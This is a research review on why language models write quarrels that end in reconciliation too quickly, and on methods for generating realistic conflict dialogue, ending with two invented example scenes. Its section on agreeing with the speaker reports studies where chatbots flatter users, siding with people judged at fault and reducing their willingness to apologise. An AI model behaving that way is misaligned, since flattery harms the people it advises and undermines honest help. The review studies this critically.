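The evidence is limited. The model had about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The annotators agreed closely about mild concerns (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but only modestly about severe ones (0.31).

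Almajed and ALdayel also trained two other small models on 1,047 supportive exchanges with strong emotional reactions and, separately, on 1,047 with weak ones. Training on strong reactions led to more minimising language, which appeared in 62.1% of one model's replies to mild concerns. Training on weak reactions led to more replies with no misplaced positivity. This is the only experiment here that tested the effect of changing the emotional style of the training examples. However, a program of mediocre accuracy labelled the results, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

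### Agreeing with whoever is speaking

The evidence so far suggests that training biases models toward harmony, but this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because chatbots often discourage real people from making peace.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The most relevant test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

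Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effect of such advice. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Those who received endorsement were more convinced that they had been right. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. In letters to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

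There was no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may be because criticism made people more willing to apologise. Even so, a general preference for peace is hard to square with the results. They fit preference tuning well, because participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. If raters reward answers that take their side, training will produce more of them, whether or not they help people reconcile.

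Models may tend to agree with whoever is speaking to them, which could explain both the bad advice and the easy reconciliations. If Karim describes the quarrel to a chatbot, only Karim is speaking, so the chatbot tells him that he had his reasons, which would keep the real flatmates apart. If the model writes the quarrel itself, the invented Karim and Ruth answer each other, and each reply agrees with the one before, so they would reconcile within six turns.

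None of these studies tested this inference, but *PRISM-X* (2026) offers some support for it. It compared models' replies to people with their replies to simulated users, and an automatic grader rated the replies to simulated users as more sycophantic. One would expect this if agreement on one side encouraged agreement on the other, although the simulated users may have differed from people in other ways that affected the replies.

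Some of the earlier evidence points the other way. Huang's simulated users objected to chatbots more often than real ones did, and half of the jersey disputes between copies of Gemini ended without agreement. Those speakers had a belief to defend or points to win. A simple request for a quarrel doesn't give the model a clear goal like that, and having one may be enough to overcome the tendency to reconcile.

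A test would need a scene in which agreeing with the speaker and keeping the peace lead to different answers. For example, Ruth could ask Karim to stop talking to a neighbour who has complained, with good reason, about their music. A model that tends to agree with the speaker would have Karim take her side, while one that tends to keep the peace would have him suggest turning the music down.

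## Causes in how the dialogue is generated

The same model can write very different quarrels under different set-ups, so training can't be the whole explanation. Anyone who generates Ruth and Karim's argument can decide whether to request it all at once or a turn at a time, what each speaker knows about the other, what each wants, and when the conversation stops. A one-line request specifies none of these, so the model writes the whole argument at once, with full information about both characters, and can end the scene at any point.

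### One call or many

The most detailed test of the first choice is CoCoEval, from *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues took 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates, 50 from each of six collections. They gave a model a description of the participants, a summary of the conversation so far and the latest 30 turns, and had it write the next 30. They then compared the model's turns with what the people said next.

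Some models wrote all 30 turns in one call, and others wrote five turns or one turn per call. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored each continuation from 1 to 10 for collaborativeness, meaning how much the speakers helped each other towards their goals without delaying agreement. It also marked every turn that showed any of ten behaviours. Five were kinds of inconsistency: contradicting oneself, getting a fact wrong, misunderstanding someone, giving needless detail and repeating earlier information. The other five were uncollaborative: disagreeing persistently, interrupting, going off topic, not answering a question and leaving one's intention unclear.

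The human conversations scored 5.7 for collaborativeness. The models scored as follows:

| | 1 turn per call | 5 turns per call | 30 turns per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | 8.6 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1, prompt asking for human friction | 1.3 | 2.9 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on human talk | 5.7 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.1, ordinary prompt | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.1, prompt asking for human friction | 4.5 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
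| Claude Opus 4, ordinary prompt | 9.9 | 9.9 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4, prompt asking for human friction | 1.4 | 1.6 | not tested |

With an ordinary prompt, having GPT-4.1 write one turn per call closed about a quarter of the gap between its single-call score and the human score. This made less difference for GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4 scored 9.9 even when it wrote one turn per call.

One excerpt comes from a team designing a remote control. Thirty turns later, the real team was still arguing about whether users have to point the remote at the television, and whether carpets on the walls would absorb the signal. The prompt told GPT-4.1 not to finish the conversation, but in its single-call version the team chose the chip, the buttons and the scroll wheel, set deadlines for everyone and ended with "Let's wrap up."

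In theory, the number of calls needn't matter. A language model always writes a small piece of text at a time, and the probability of a whole dialogue is the product of the probabilities of its turns:

P(turns 1 to 30) = P(turn 1) × P(turn 2, given turn 1) × … × P(turn 30, given turns 1 to 29).

A model that only continued a transcript would therefore produce the same range of dialogues whether or not it paused after each turn. But asking a tuned model for 30 turns at once means asking for one complete answer, which usually has a tidy ending, while a single turn doesn't need an ending. This would explain the remote-control meeting, though Kamoi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

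The extra friction in turn-by-turn dialogues also wasn't very human-like. The judge marked an average of 5.5 behaviours in each human continuation and 3.0 in each of GPT-4.1's, but 2.5 of those 3.0 were repetition or needless detail. GPT-4.1's speakers never interrupted, dodged a question or left their intentions unclear. All of their persistent disagreement came from one collection of public debates, where it appeared in 1.40 turns per continuation, compared with 0.34 for people. When GPT-4.1 played the user in 25 conversations with a chatbot, also one turn at a time, its users disagreed persistently less often than real ones, in 0.20 turns compared with 0.92.

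### Asking for more friction

Kamoi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they listed the ten behaviours in the prompt and asked that they appear about as often as they had in the conversation so far. In turn-by-turn generation, this lowered GPT-4.1's score from 8.6 to 1.3, far below the human score. In single-call generation, the score fell only from 9.7 to 9.4.

The overshoot may come from repeating the request. Humans show 5.5 behaviours in 30 turns, so most turns have none. If the prompt for every turn includes the list and the model adds just one behaviour each time, the dialogue will contain 30. Adding "make it realistic, with some friction" to a single request for Ruth and Karim's quarrel may therefore change little, but repeating it at every turn may create too much friction for them to hold a conversation.

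GPT-5.1's turn-by-turn score with this prompt, 4.5, looks much closer to the human one, but the dialogues contained far too many misunderstandings. In one, a professor explains that he isn't proposing to change certain values. The next speaker asks whether they would be changing those values a bit, and he has to explain again.

The second remedy was to train GPT-4.1 further on human conversations. Turn by turn, the fine-tuned model matched the human score of 5.7, and it came close to the human rate of persistent disagreement. But the overall score did not reflect how often it repeated information (3.8 turns per continuation, compared with 0.7 for people) or gave needless detail (2.4, compared with 0.4). In one exchange, the speakers said "Exactly", "Yeah, that makes sense", "That's right", "Alright" and "Okay" in five consecutive turns.

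### How far to trust the scores

The five doctoral students who checked the judge by scoring 54 of the conversations often disagreed with each other. On collaborativeness, the average correlation between each student's scores and the mean of the other four was only 0.44. The judge's correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.59, but still too weak to rely on the score of any one dialogue.

Averages over 300 conversations are more dependable, because random errors mostly cancel out. The 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 6.0 for people and 8.3 to 8.8 for turn-by-turn GPT-4.1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But averaging doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. In a sample of 1,080 turns, the judge found 42 with unclear intent, while the students found about ten. Unclear intent accounts for roughly a quarter of the behaviours the judge found in human conversations,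 so the total for people may overstate how difficult they are.

The counts also depend on the judge. In the same sample, o4-mini found two turns of persistent disagreement, GPT-5.1 found none, Claude Opus 4 found 32, and the students found an average of 4.4.

All the generated conversations that the students checked came from the setting with 30 turns per call, so no person confirmed that the turn-by-turn dialogues were less collaborative. The evidence that ordinary prompts produce overly smooth meetings is therefore stronger than the evidence for the difference between 8.6 and 9.7, and 5.7 is not a precise target.

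### One writer who knows both minds

CoCoEval can't show what happens when speakers keep secrets, because the model always saw every participant's hidden agenda, even when it wrote only one turn. Secrets can make a quarrel much longer. Suppose Karim lost his job in January and Ruth has already been to see another flat, and neither has told the other. Two people would need time to find this out and might first accuse each other of the wrong things.

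When one model writes both characters, neither character's thoughts are hidden from it, so it can have Karim confess to exactly what is bothering Ruth and steer towards their agreement from the first line. In the original scene, Ruth says that the silence hurt more than the money, as though she knew Karim was ready to explain his silence, which he does next.

*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of generating such scenes, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which are now very old models. In script mode, one model had all the information about both characters and wrote the whole dialogue at once. In agents mode, a separate model played each character and had only that character's goals and secrets. The third mode, mind readers, also used separate models but gave each one the other character's goals and secrets too.

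When the characters bargained over something for sale, 94% of scripts ended in a deal, compared with 30% of dialogues between separate agents. In another task, two strangers at a party had to work out whether they had a friend in common. On average, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the scripts and 39% of the way through the agents' dialogues. The script writer had both lists of friends, so its characters could appear to guess the right name almost immediately.

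The mind readers did about as well as characters in scripts at finding a mutual friend, a task where the only obstacle is missing information. In the bargaining task, they achieved their goals significantly less often than characters in scripts did, even though each knew the price the other wanted. Knowing that Karim can afford only £50 a month doesn't make Ruth willing to accept it. Having a single writer therefore seems to have an effect beyond giving that writer knowledge of both sides, perhaps because two separate speakers can each hold out for their own goal. Knowing all their characters' secrets also doesn't stop human screenwriters from writing long fights.

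In one of the study's examples, Naomi has been driving for five hours on a road trip with her friend Lena. Naomi wants Lena to take over, but Lena wants to rest. When separate models play them, Naomi asks Lena to drive and Lena politely avoids it. In the script, Naomi yawns, and Lena notices and suggests finding somewhere to stop. Naomi never makes her request, so Lena never has to refuse it, and neither gives anything up.

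The study has no human figures for the bargaining task, so it can't show whether 94% or 30% is closer to real life. Its human raters generally found the scripts more natural, probably in part because the separate agents were so wordy. Choosing the dialogues that sound most natural might therefore also mean choosing the ones that reach agreement too easily.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers always report which mode they used. They had to read the code of *Generative Agents* to learn how it produced its conversations, and found that the initial version used script mode. That may partly explain why the simulated town was so polite and Isabella rarely said no.

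### Speakers who never agree

A comparison in *Resonant Minds* (2026) suggests that newer systems have the same problem. In its example dialogues, the characters in a script agree quickly but reveal private limits they were supposed to conceal, while separate agents keep their secrets and often fail to agree. These are illustrations from one negotiation scenario, but the pattern is the same as in 2024.

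However, separate speakers can also be far too stubborn. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) simulated negotiations over financial trading rules and emergency electricity cuts. Each of the five parties had private objectives and limits it wouldn't cross. The models saw the last five turns and took one action at a time. After 15 turns, an authority would decide anything still open. When the models kept no structured notes, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement.

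Turning on the models' private reasoning did not change how the dialogues ended. When DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the electricity negotiations with reasoning on, the parties took a softer line as they went along in 93% of runs. Each run also unfolded differently from all the others, but none ended in agreement. Dialogue can therefore vary and seem flexible but still end the same way every time.

The endings changed when each party kept private notes on its own concessions, the others' concessions and the open issues. With these notes, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4.1 reached agreement in 116 of 135 runs. Giving the models the same notes ready-made had no effect, so forgetting the earlier turns can't be the main reason for the deadlock. The headings in the notes may have encouraged the models to concede, as Andric acknowledges. The runs with notes were also suspiciously uniform, with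 almost all ending in compromise.

Some of the stubbornness may have been sensible, because the parties lost nothing by holding out and the authority might have ruled in their favour. But simple programs that followed textbook concession strategies agreed in most runs under the same rules, so the rules didn't prevent agreement. Andric cites research in which real negotiations over regulations reached full consensus about a third of the time. The models went from almost never agreeing to nearly always agreeing, with no rate close to that in between.

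### What the speakers want and when they stop

Two speakers given opposite opinions may still come to agree. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one assigned to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. Another model rated each turn from 0 to 1 for agreement with the other side. When each model debated a copy of itself, Grok 4.1 averaged 0.12 and Nvidia's Nemotron averaged 0.84.

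The debaters also answered a questionnaire about their position after every turn. When they faced a different model, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen debaters tended to drift towards neutral from both sides. Some GPT debaters who were supposed to oppose the proposal became more supportive of it, while Grok's position hardly changed.

Giving up an opinion about public policy has no consequences for a model, unlike giving up the points at stake in the jersey dispute. A prompt in which Karim "disagrees with Ruth about the rent" may therefore sustain a quarrel less well than one in which he has £300 to last until Friday and needs it for a train to his mother's.

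The rule for stopping a dialogue can change how often it ends in agreement, even if the speakers behave the same way. Suppose each turn has a 10% chance of producing an agreement and a 5% chance that someone walks away. If dialogues stop after six turns, about 42% will have ended in agreement. If they run until the speakers agree or someone walks away, 67% will. If the speakers can't leave and must continue until they agree, all the dialogues will end in agreement.

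Some set-ups therefore give speakers an explicit way to leave the conversation, as the jersey dispute did. *Echoing* (2025), for example, gives its agents a tool for ending it. A fixed length causes a different problem when the speakers settle early. If Ruth and Karim agree on the rent in turn six and the prompt asks for 30 turns, the model may fill the other 24 with thanks.

### When two copies of a model keep talking

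The most extreme examples of such thanks come from conversations with no assigned subject. For the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most of the conversations were about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points.

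Letting the copies end the conversation at any time usually kept them from reaching the spiritual phase. They stopped after about seven turns, though they still discussed consciousness and expressed a great deal of gratitude. Claude also reached the spiritual phase within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though it had a specific task or role.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models for its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those by models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Most conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 ended with the copies sending each other single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. In one, the two copies thanked each other,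 promised to let the other have the last word, and then kept sending symbols.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reaches the bliss state, as do Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, all within the first half of the dialogue. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because the paper counts a final phase of "symbolic compression" as bliss, and that phase might include some of the emoji exchanges that Anthropic counted separately.

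Ko and Geiping relay a possible explanation from the blogger Scott Alexander, that each copy responds slightly more warmly than the other did. If every reply is 10% warmer than the last, the warmth grows to 1.8 times its original level after six replies and 17 times after 30. If every reply is 10% cooler, only 4% remains after 30. A small difference in how a model responds to kindness could therefore lead to a very different ending.

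Their debates offer some support for this. Models flattered their opponents more when paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than when they debated copies of themselves, so using two different models doesn't necessarily prevent the effect. But the debaters' positions didn't keep growing more extreme, so not everything in a conversation builds up this way.

Neither copy of Claude had wronged the other or owed it money, so these conversations are not evidence of easy reconciliation. At most, they suggest why a generated dialogue might become sweeter after the speakers have made up. This kind of reinforcement needs some initial warmth and several turns to grow, but Karim gives in on the second turn, right after Ruth accuses him of not paying. If models simply returned a stronger version of whatever they received, he would have shouted back. In the jersey dispute, too, copies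 of Claude almost never answered a threat or an accusation with another.

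## Generating conflicts that do not resolve too early

Someone who needs realistic quarrels can generate them in five steps:

1. Fix how many quarrels will end in each way.
2. Give each speaker private facts and a reason to refuse.
3. Generate one turn at a time.
4. Set conditions for when a speaker may soften.
5. Check the finished set, for stubbornness as well as for easy reconciliation.

No one seems to have tested all five steps together on quarrels. The evidence for them comes from separate systems, most of which simulate therapy clients or customers. Each step can also make the dialogues worse.

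### Fix the endings

When a model writes each quarrel separately, it can't take into account how the earlier ones ended, so whoever generates the set has to plan the mix of endings. Out of 100 quarrels between flatmates about rent, 20 might end in full agreement, 35 in partial agreement, 30 in silence and 15 with someone moving out. These numbers are invented, because there are no records of how such arguments usually end. Jersey disputes and dinner-table arguments end very differently, so a plan should name the human conversations it imitates.

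The best evidence that endings need separate attention comes from TRACER, the simulator that Chen and colleagues trained on conversations between customers and merchants' sales assistants. They first trained a small open model to imitate the customers' messages. After this stage alone, its simulated customers refused far too often, with only 12.2% giving their contact details, compared with 51% of real customers. Yet their messages were fairly convincing. Annotators who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked the real one 61.8% of the time, compared with more than 98% when a general-purpose model had played the customer.

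In the next stage, the simulator held whole conversations and received rewards for resembling the real customer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rated the customer's interest at each turn from 0 to 5. Half of the reward depended on matching the final rating, and 30% on matching how the ratings developed. If the real customer took T turns, the simulated one took S, and D is the total difference between their ratings after dynamic time warping, the reward for development is

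exp(−(D + |S − T|) / T).

A perfect match scores 1. If the real customer took six turns, the simulated one took eight and D is 1, the score is exp(−3/6), or about 0.61. The researchers cut this score by 80% when the simulated ratings hardly changed. This stops the simulator from keeping one attitude throughout, but it may also penalise an accurate imitation of a customer who was never interested.

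This second stage brought the conversion rate up to the human level, and annotators could no longer tell the simulated customers from real ones (49.5% correct). The simulation also better matched which kinds of customers refuse. Within groups of similar customers, the real and simulated rates differed by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 39 to 47 points for the other simulators.

The 51% partly reflects the researchers' choice to balance the test set between groups that mostly gave their details and groups that mostly didn't. The method also needs thousands of real conversations with known endings. For quarrels, the nearest substitute may be the jersey disputes, which cover only one scenario.

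Without such training, it is better to vary the circumstances so that some quarrels are hard to settle than to tell the model how each one should end. A model told the ending may give it away, as GPT-4 seems to have done when D'Costa and colleagues assigned it constructive and destructive conflicts. Generating extra quarrels and keeping those that fit the plan is suitable only for small corrections. If nine in ten quarrels end in reconciliation and the plan calls for 45 that don't, getting them takes about 450 attempts, and the 45 may be the ones in which the dialogue became confused.

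### Give each speaker private facts and a reason to refuse

As the previous section described, separate speakers who each had their own secrets reached far fewer deals than characters written by one model. PatientAct, the simulated therapy client by Sabour and colleagues, goes further and leaves some of a character's secrets out of that character's own prompt.

The prompt for the model playing the client always includes the client's basic situation. The system stores the rest of the profile as separate items, each of which becomes available at a set level of trust on a scale from 1 to 4. This threshold is low for trouble getting out of bed and high for a childhood rejection. Trust starts at 2.5 and, after each exchange, stays the same or changes by 0.25 or 0.5, so reaching a memory with a threshold of 3.5 takes at least two gains of 0.5 or four of 0.25. If the therapist raises the subject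 earlier, the model receives only the information that the topic is sensitive.

The system then chooses an emotional reaction and a behaviour before writing the reply. When the behaviour is resistance, it also chooses one of seven forms, such as giving short answers, changing the subject or agreeing without meaning it.

Sabour and colleagues compared PatientAct with three older systems in 40 clinical situations, using GPT-4o for every system. People with a background in psychology rated 80 of the conversations from 1 to 5. PatientAct scored 3.82 for the quality of its resistance and 4.15 for realism, while the best scores among the older systems were 3.15 and 3.52. When they put the whole profile into the prompt, the resistance rating fell to 2.78, lower than any older system's. When they kept the separate items but removed the thresholds, the rating was 2.88.

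This suggests that Karim's prompt shouldn't mention his lost shifts until he might plausibly admit to them. Until then, the model may write lines that contradict the missing fact, such as Karim complaining about working late, so the prompt should at least say that he avoids talking about work.

A secret isn't enough to sustain a quarrel if Karim has nothing to lose by revealing it. He also needs a reason to refuse, such as a train fare he can't otherwise afford. But the reason should still let him accept at least one possible offer, unless the plan calls for deadlock.

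### Generate one turn at a time

Hiding information from a speaker requires separate model calls, which also reduce the pressure to finish the scene. But repeating a general request for friction in every call can produce far too much conflict. A more specific approach is to have the model decide what the speaker is trying to do before it writes the line.

ResistClient, the simulated client from *Beyond Compliance*, goes through three steps before it writes a reply. It works out which parts of the client's history matter at that moment, then how the conversation so far has left the client feeling, and then whether and how the client will resist.

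The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 add resistance to 1,849 Chinese counselling conversations at points where the counsellor had said something likely to provoke it. The model added at most one main episode per conversation and rewrote no more than the client's reply and the next three turns. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these conversations. Counsellors scored samples of its reasoning and replies, including whether each reply matched the decision reached in its reasoning, and further training rewarded high scores.

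One test measured whether the model resisted in the right places. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's resistance that was correct with the share of the expected resistance that it produced, and 100 is perfect. ResistClient scored 74.4, the version trained only on the rewritten conversations scored 68.3, and a prompted GPT-5.1 scored 61.0. GPT-5.1 resisted about as often as ResistClient, so it lost points mainly by resisting in the wrong places.

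Complete sessions gave similar results. ResistClient cooperated in 60.8% of its replies, against 87.9% for Patient-ψ, an older simulator that works from a profile alone. Another older system, whose clients were set to be unreceptive, cooperated about as often as ResistClient (62.3%). Counsellors still rated it less realistic, at 2.01 out of 3 against ResistClient's 2.39, so more resistance alone doesn't explain ResistClient's advantage.

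One weakness of these results is that a language model, DeepSeek, wrote the resistance that ResistClient learned from, so the F1 score partly measures how well ResistClient reproduced the difficult clients that DeepSeek generated. Another is that the same four counsellors labelled the data and rated the results.

The approach is easy to apply to the flatmates' dialogue. Before each of Karim's turns, the model could choose a move such as "dispute the total" and note why he makes it. The note should stay out of the dialogue, or Karim will start explaining his motives again.

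### Control when the speakers may soften

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Couple Conflict*, built a simulated couple for therapists to practise on. Alex, the demanding partner, criticises and escalates quickly. Jordan withdraws, defends and resists apologising. After the therapist speaks, a controller (another prompted language model) reads the latest messages and decides which of six stages the session has reached. The stage determines how the partners behave:

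| Stage | Alex | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Is brief, with a hint of attitude | Is brief and guarded |
| Problem raising | Gives detailed examples of what Jordan did wrong | Plays down the problem or complains back |
| Escalation | Demands immediate change and brings up the past | Shuts down, turns sarcastic or counter-attacks |
| De-escalation | Argues with the therapist, then begins to consider other views | Opens up cautiously |
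| Enactment | Tells Jordan how Alex feels, with less blame | Shares feelings and helps look for solutions |
| Wrap-up | Shows some relief but doubts that the agreements will last | Is calmer and perhaps grateful |

The stages came from research on couples and interviews with two therapists. The couple can move back and forth between most of them. During problem raising and escalation, Alex and Jordan can argue with each other for several turns unless the therapist interrupts. Fixed rules sometimes override the controller. The couple can't escalate in the first five turns, and must escalate at turn seven if they haven't already.

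In a pilot with five therapists, the quarrels sometimes lasted so long that the therapists never reached the later stages. The researchers therefore added a rule that forces de-escalation once the therapist has intervened twice.

In the main experiment, 21 licensed therapists spent 15 minutes with this couple and 15 with a simpler one, in random order and without knowing how the two differed. The simpler agents had only a name, a role as a member of the couple, a scenario and a difficulty level. The scenarios were about an affair and a partner's depression.

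| | Couple with stages | Simpler couple |
|---|---|---|
| Overall realism, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 2.71 |
| Realism of replies, from 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 2.86 |
| Expected value for trainees, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 2.62 |
| Turns that fit the demanding or withdrawing role | 70.7% | 4.9% |
| Turns consistent with the speaker's earlier ones | 87.9% | 93.7% |

The advantage in realism was largest during escalation, at about 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 for greetings. One therapist said that the couple "started fighting, just as they do at home".

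The gap in role consistency is less impressive than it looks, because nobody had told the simpler agents that Alex should demand and Jordan withdraw. Their 4.9% mainly shows that they didn't happen to behave that way. The judge of the roles was also GPT-4o rather than a person. The therapists' ratings are stronger evidence that the whole design works, but they don't isolate the controller's contribution, because the couple with stages also had contrasting personalities.

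The rule that partners must soften after two interventions by the therapist, however clumsy, makes sense in a 15-minute lesson, but it would bring back easy reconciliation in a generator of quarrels. The partners' instructions also suggest relief and gratitude if the therapist then closes the session. Only four of the seven real couples' sessions that Wang and colleagues examined contained any de-escalation.

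A better approach is to make softening depend on what the other person does. In PatientAct, trust rises when the therapist respects a refusal and falls when the therapist pushes too hard. The prompt also includes the rule that a client who has cooperated for two or more turns naturally pulls back. In one session, the client deflected a question at the fourth turn, shared something and retreated at the seventh, and asked for help at the tenth, with her problem still unsolved.

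For the flatmates, the controller might let Karim explain himself only after Ruth concedes a point to him. It might let Ruth accept an offer only after she learns why he stopped paying and hears an amount and a date. Neither condition requires her to forgive him, and in some quarrels the circumstances will make one condition impossible to meet.

Such conditions can make the characters mechanical. If Ruth always softens as soon as Karim names a date, the same line will start every reconciliation. If she instead had a 50% chance of softening on each turn after the condition is met, she would still be holding out after two turns in a quarter of these quarrels. The controller will also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues' controller agreed with human annotators on the stage in about 83% of cases.

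### When stubbornness becomes the fault

A speaker who always refuses is as unresponsive as one who always accepts. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) had 94 novice counsellors each practise with three simulated patients. Experienced counsellors had helped write the patients' instructions, which included responding to encouragement with hesitation.

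Between 88 and 92 of the 94 participants rated each patient as authentic. But one complained that a patient seemed stuck "in a loop", politely refusing every suggestion. This participant said that by the third or fourth question, most real people would lie and call the suggestion a good idea, just to end the conversation. Another participant welcomed the "stubbornness" as a gentle introduction to resistant clients, and a third found it discouraging.

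Practising with stubborn patients may also have led participants to show less empathy. Among the half of participants who practised without feedback, the share of messages that made an inappropriate suggestion fell by 5.9 percentage points between the first and last patients, but the share that showed strong empathy also fell, by 9.6 points. Louie and colleagues point out that the patients resisted suggestions but didn't respond any differently to empathy, so participants had no reason to keep offering it. The last patient was also less forthcoming about emotions than the others, which could explain part of the decline in empathy. Participants who received automated feedback on their messages showed no such decline.

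In *Scaffolding Empathy*, Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) built a simulated patient who misuses alcohol, for counsellors learning to help people find their own reasons to change. They warn that positivity bias makes resistant or deceptive patients hard to simulate, although counsellors need to practise with them. Their patient has changing levels of self-control, confidence, self-awareness and craving, so that what the counsellor says can make a difference.

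Both concerns are reasonable, but uniformly adding or removing resistance can't address them together. A generator should make resistance depend on the situation. Models can also resist too much without being told to be difficult. In the TRACER study, three models designed for role-play gave their contact details in only 9.9% to 26.2% of conversations, far below the human rate.

### Check the finished set

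The first check compares the endings with the plan. If the circumstances should lead to 20 full settlements in 100 quarrels, the actual number will usually fall between 12 and 28 by chance. A result of 45 would mean that the speakers still settle too easily, while a result of 3 would mean that they have become too stubborn.

Even when the right number of quarrels settle, they may be the wrong ones, so a tester should also compare Ruth's answers to good and bad offers. Suppose she softens after 50% of offers with a date and an amount, and after 10% of vague ones. The 40-point difference shows that the offer matters to her. If she softens equally often after both kinds, whether 90% or 5% of the time, she isn't responding to what Karim says.

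People should then read a sample of the dialogues. Sabour and colleagues' list of artificial signs includes a session that moves neatly from problem to insight to plan. Readers could also look for the opposite fault, such as refusals that repeat the same point, ignore a new offer or have no reason. The five questions about apologies are useful here too. Readers should also check the sums and dates, because private facts and changing instructions can lead to contradictions.

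A language model shouldn't make the final decision about whether to keep part of a system. When Sabour and colleagues removed the steps that choose a reaction and a form of resistance, their LLM judge rated the reduced system above the full one on all five qualities, but human raters rated it lower on all five.

Readers also shouldn't discard every quick or friendly reconciliation. If the plan includes a few flatmates who make up in six turns, deleting those dialogues would replace a bias toward easy reconciliation with a bias against it.

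### Ruth and Karim, with a partial repair

The two scenes below are invented to illustrate the procedure, so they aren't evidence that a model would write them. In the first, the flatmates have these private circumstances:

| | Ruth | Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Hasn't told the other | She has been to see a room elsewhere | His employer cut his shifts in January |
| Has a complaint about | The rent | The boiler, which Ruth promised to get fixed |
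| Has a reason to refuse | She owes her sister money | He has £300 and needs some of it to visit his mother |

> "You haven't paid your half since February," Ruth said. "I've covered £2,400, and some of that was my sister's." Karim put down his bag. "Did you take off the gas bill?" "What gas bill?" "March. I paid the whole thing. A hundred and eighty quid." Ruth worked it out. "Fine, £2,310. Where is it?" "Can I take my coat off?" "You've had since February to take your coat off." He went into the kitchen and ran the tap. "I'm up at five," he said. "Can we not do this now?" "You said that in May." "And you said you'd get the boiler fixed in April." "The boiler isn't two thousand pounds, Karim." He drank half the water. "They cut my shifts," he said. "In January." Ruth sat down. "You let me ask my sister for money, and you knew in January?" "I thought they'd put them back." "How much have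 you got?" "Three hundred. I need some of it for the train to Mum's." "So how much can I have?" "A hundred and fifty. Friday." "And July?" "I don't know about July." "I went to see a room last week," Ruth said. He looked at her. "Are you taking it?" "I don't know. Bring me the hundred and fifty on Friday." "Okay," he said, and then, when she was at the door, "I should have told you." "Yes," said Ruth. "You should have."

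Ruth no longer says that she can't keep doing this, but shows it later when she mentions the room. Karim answers her complaint by asking about the total instead of confessing, and he turns out to be partly right. She takes her £90 share of the gas bill off the debt, which meets the condition for him to explain himself later.

He still doesn't do so straight away, and he resists in several ways. He asks to take off his coat, tries to postpone the conversation and brings up the boiler. When he finally mentions his shifts, he uses four words and doesn't analyse his shame. The news makes Ruth angrier, because it means he let her borrow money without telling her.

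The agreement costs Karim half of what he has, but it leaves £2,160 unpaid and doesn't settle what happens in July. He apologizes after the deal, and only for his silence. Ruth agrees that he should have told her but doesn't forgive him.

### Ruth and Karim, ending in silence

In the other version, Karim still works full-time. He has lent his rent money to his brother and promised not to tell anyone.

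> "You haven't paid your half since February," Ruth said. "I've covered £2,400, and some of that was my sister's." "I know," said Karim. "I'll sort it." "When?" "This week." "You said this week in May." "Well, now I'm saying it again." He hung his coat on top of hers. "Have they cut your hours?" "No, work's fine." "So where's it going?" "Nowhere. I said I'll sort it." "I had to borrow money, Karim." "I never asked you to." Ruth waited. He was going through the post. "Is that it?" she said. He found a letter with his name on it, took it to his room and shut the door. On Thursday she texted him her bank details, and a minute later the app showed that he had read them. On Friday evening he came in, saw the kitchen light on and went straight to bed.

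Karim agrees even sooner than he did in the original scene, but only to end the conversation, much as the trainee counsellor said real people would. A program that counts agreements might mark this as an easy reconciliation. Ruth then offers him an excuse by asking about his hours, and a character written to make peace would probably take it. Karim turns it down because it isn't true and the real explanation isn't his to give. Ruth doesn't learn why he stopped paying, so the condition for her to soften is never met.

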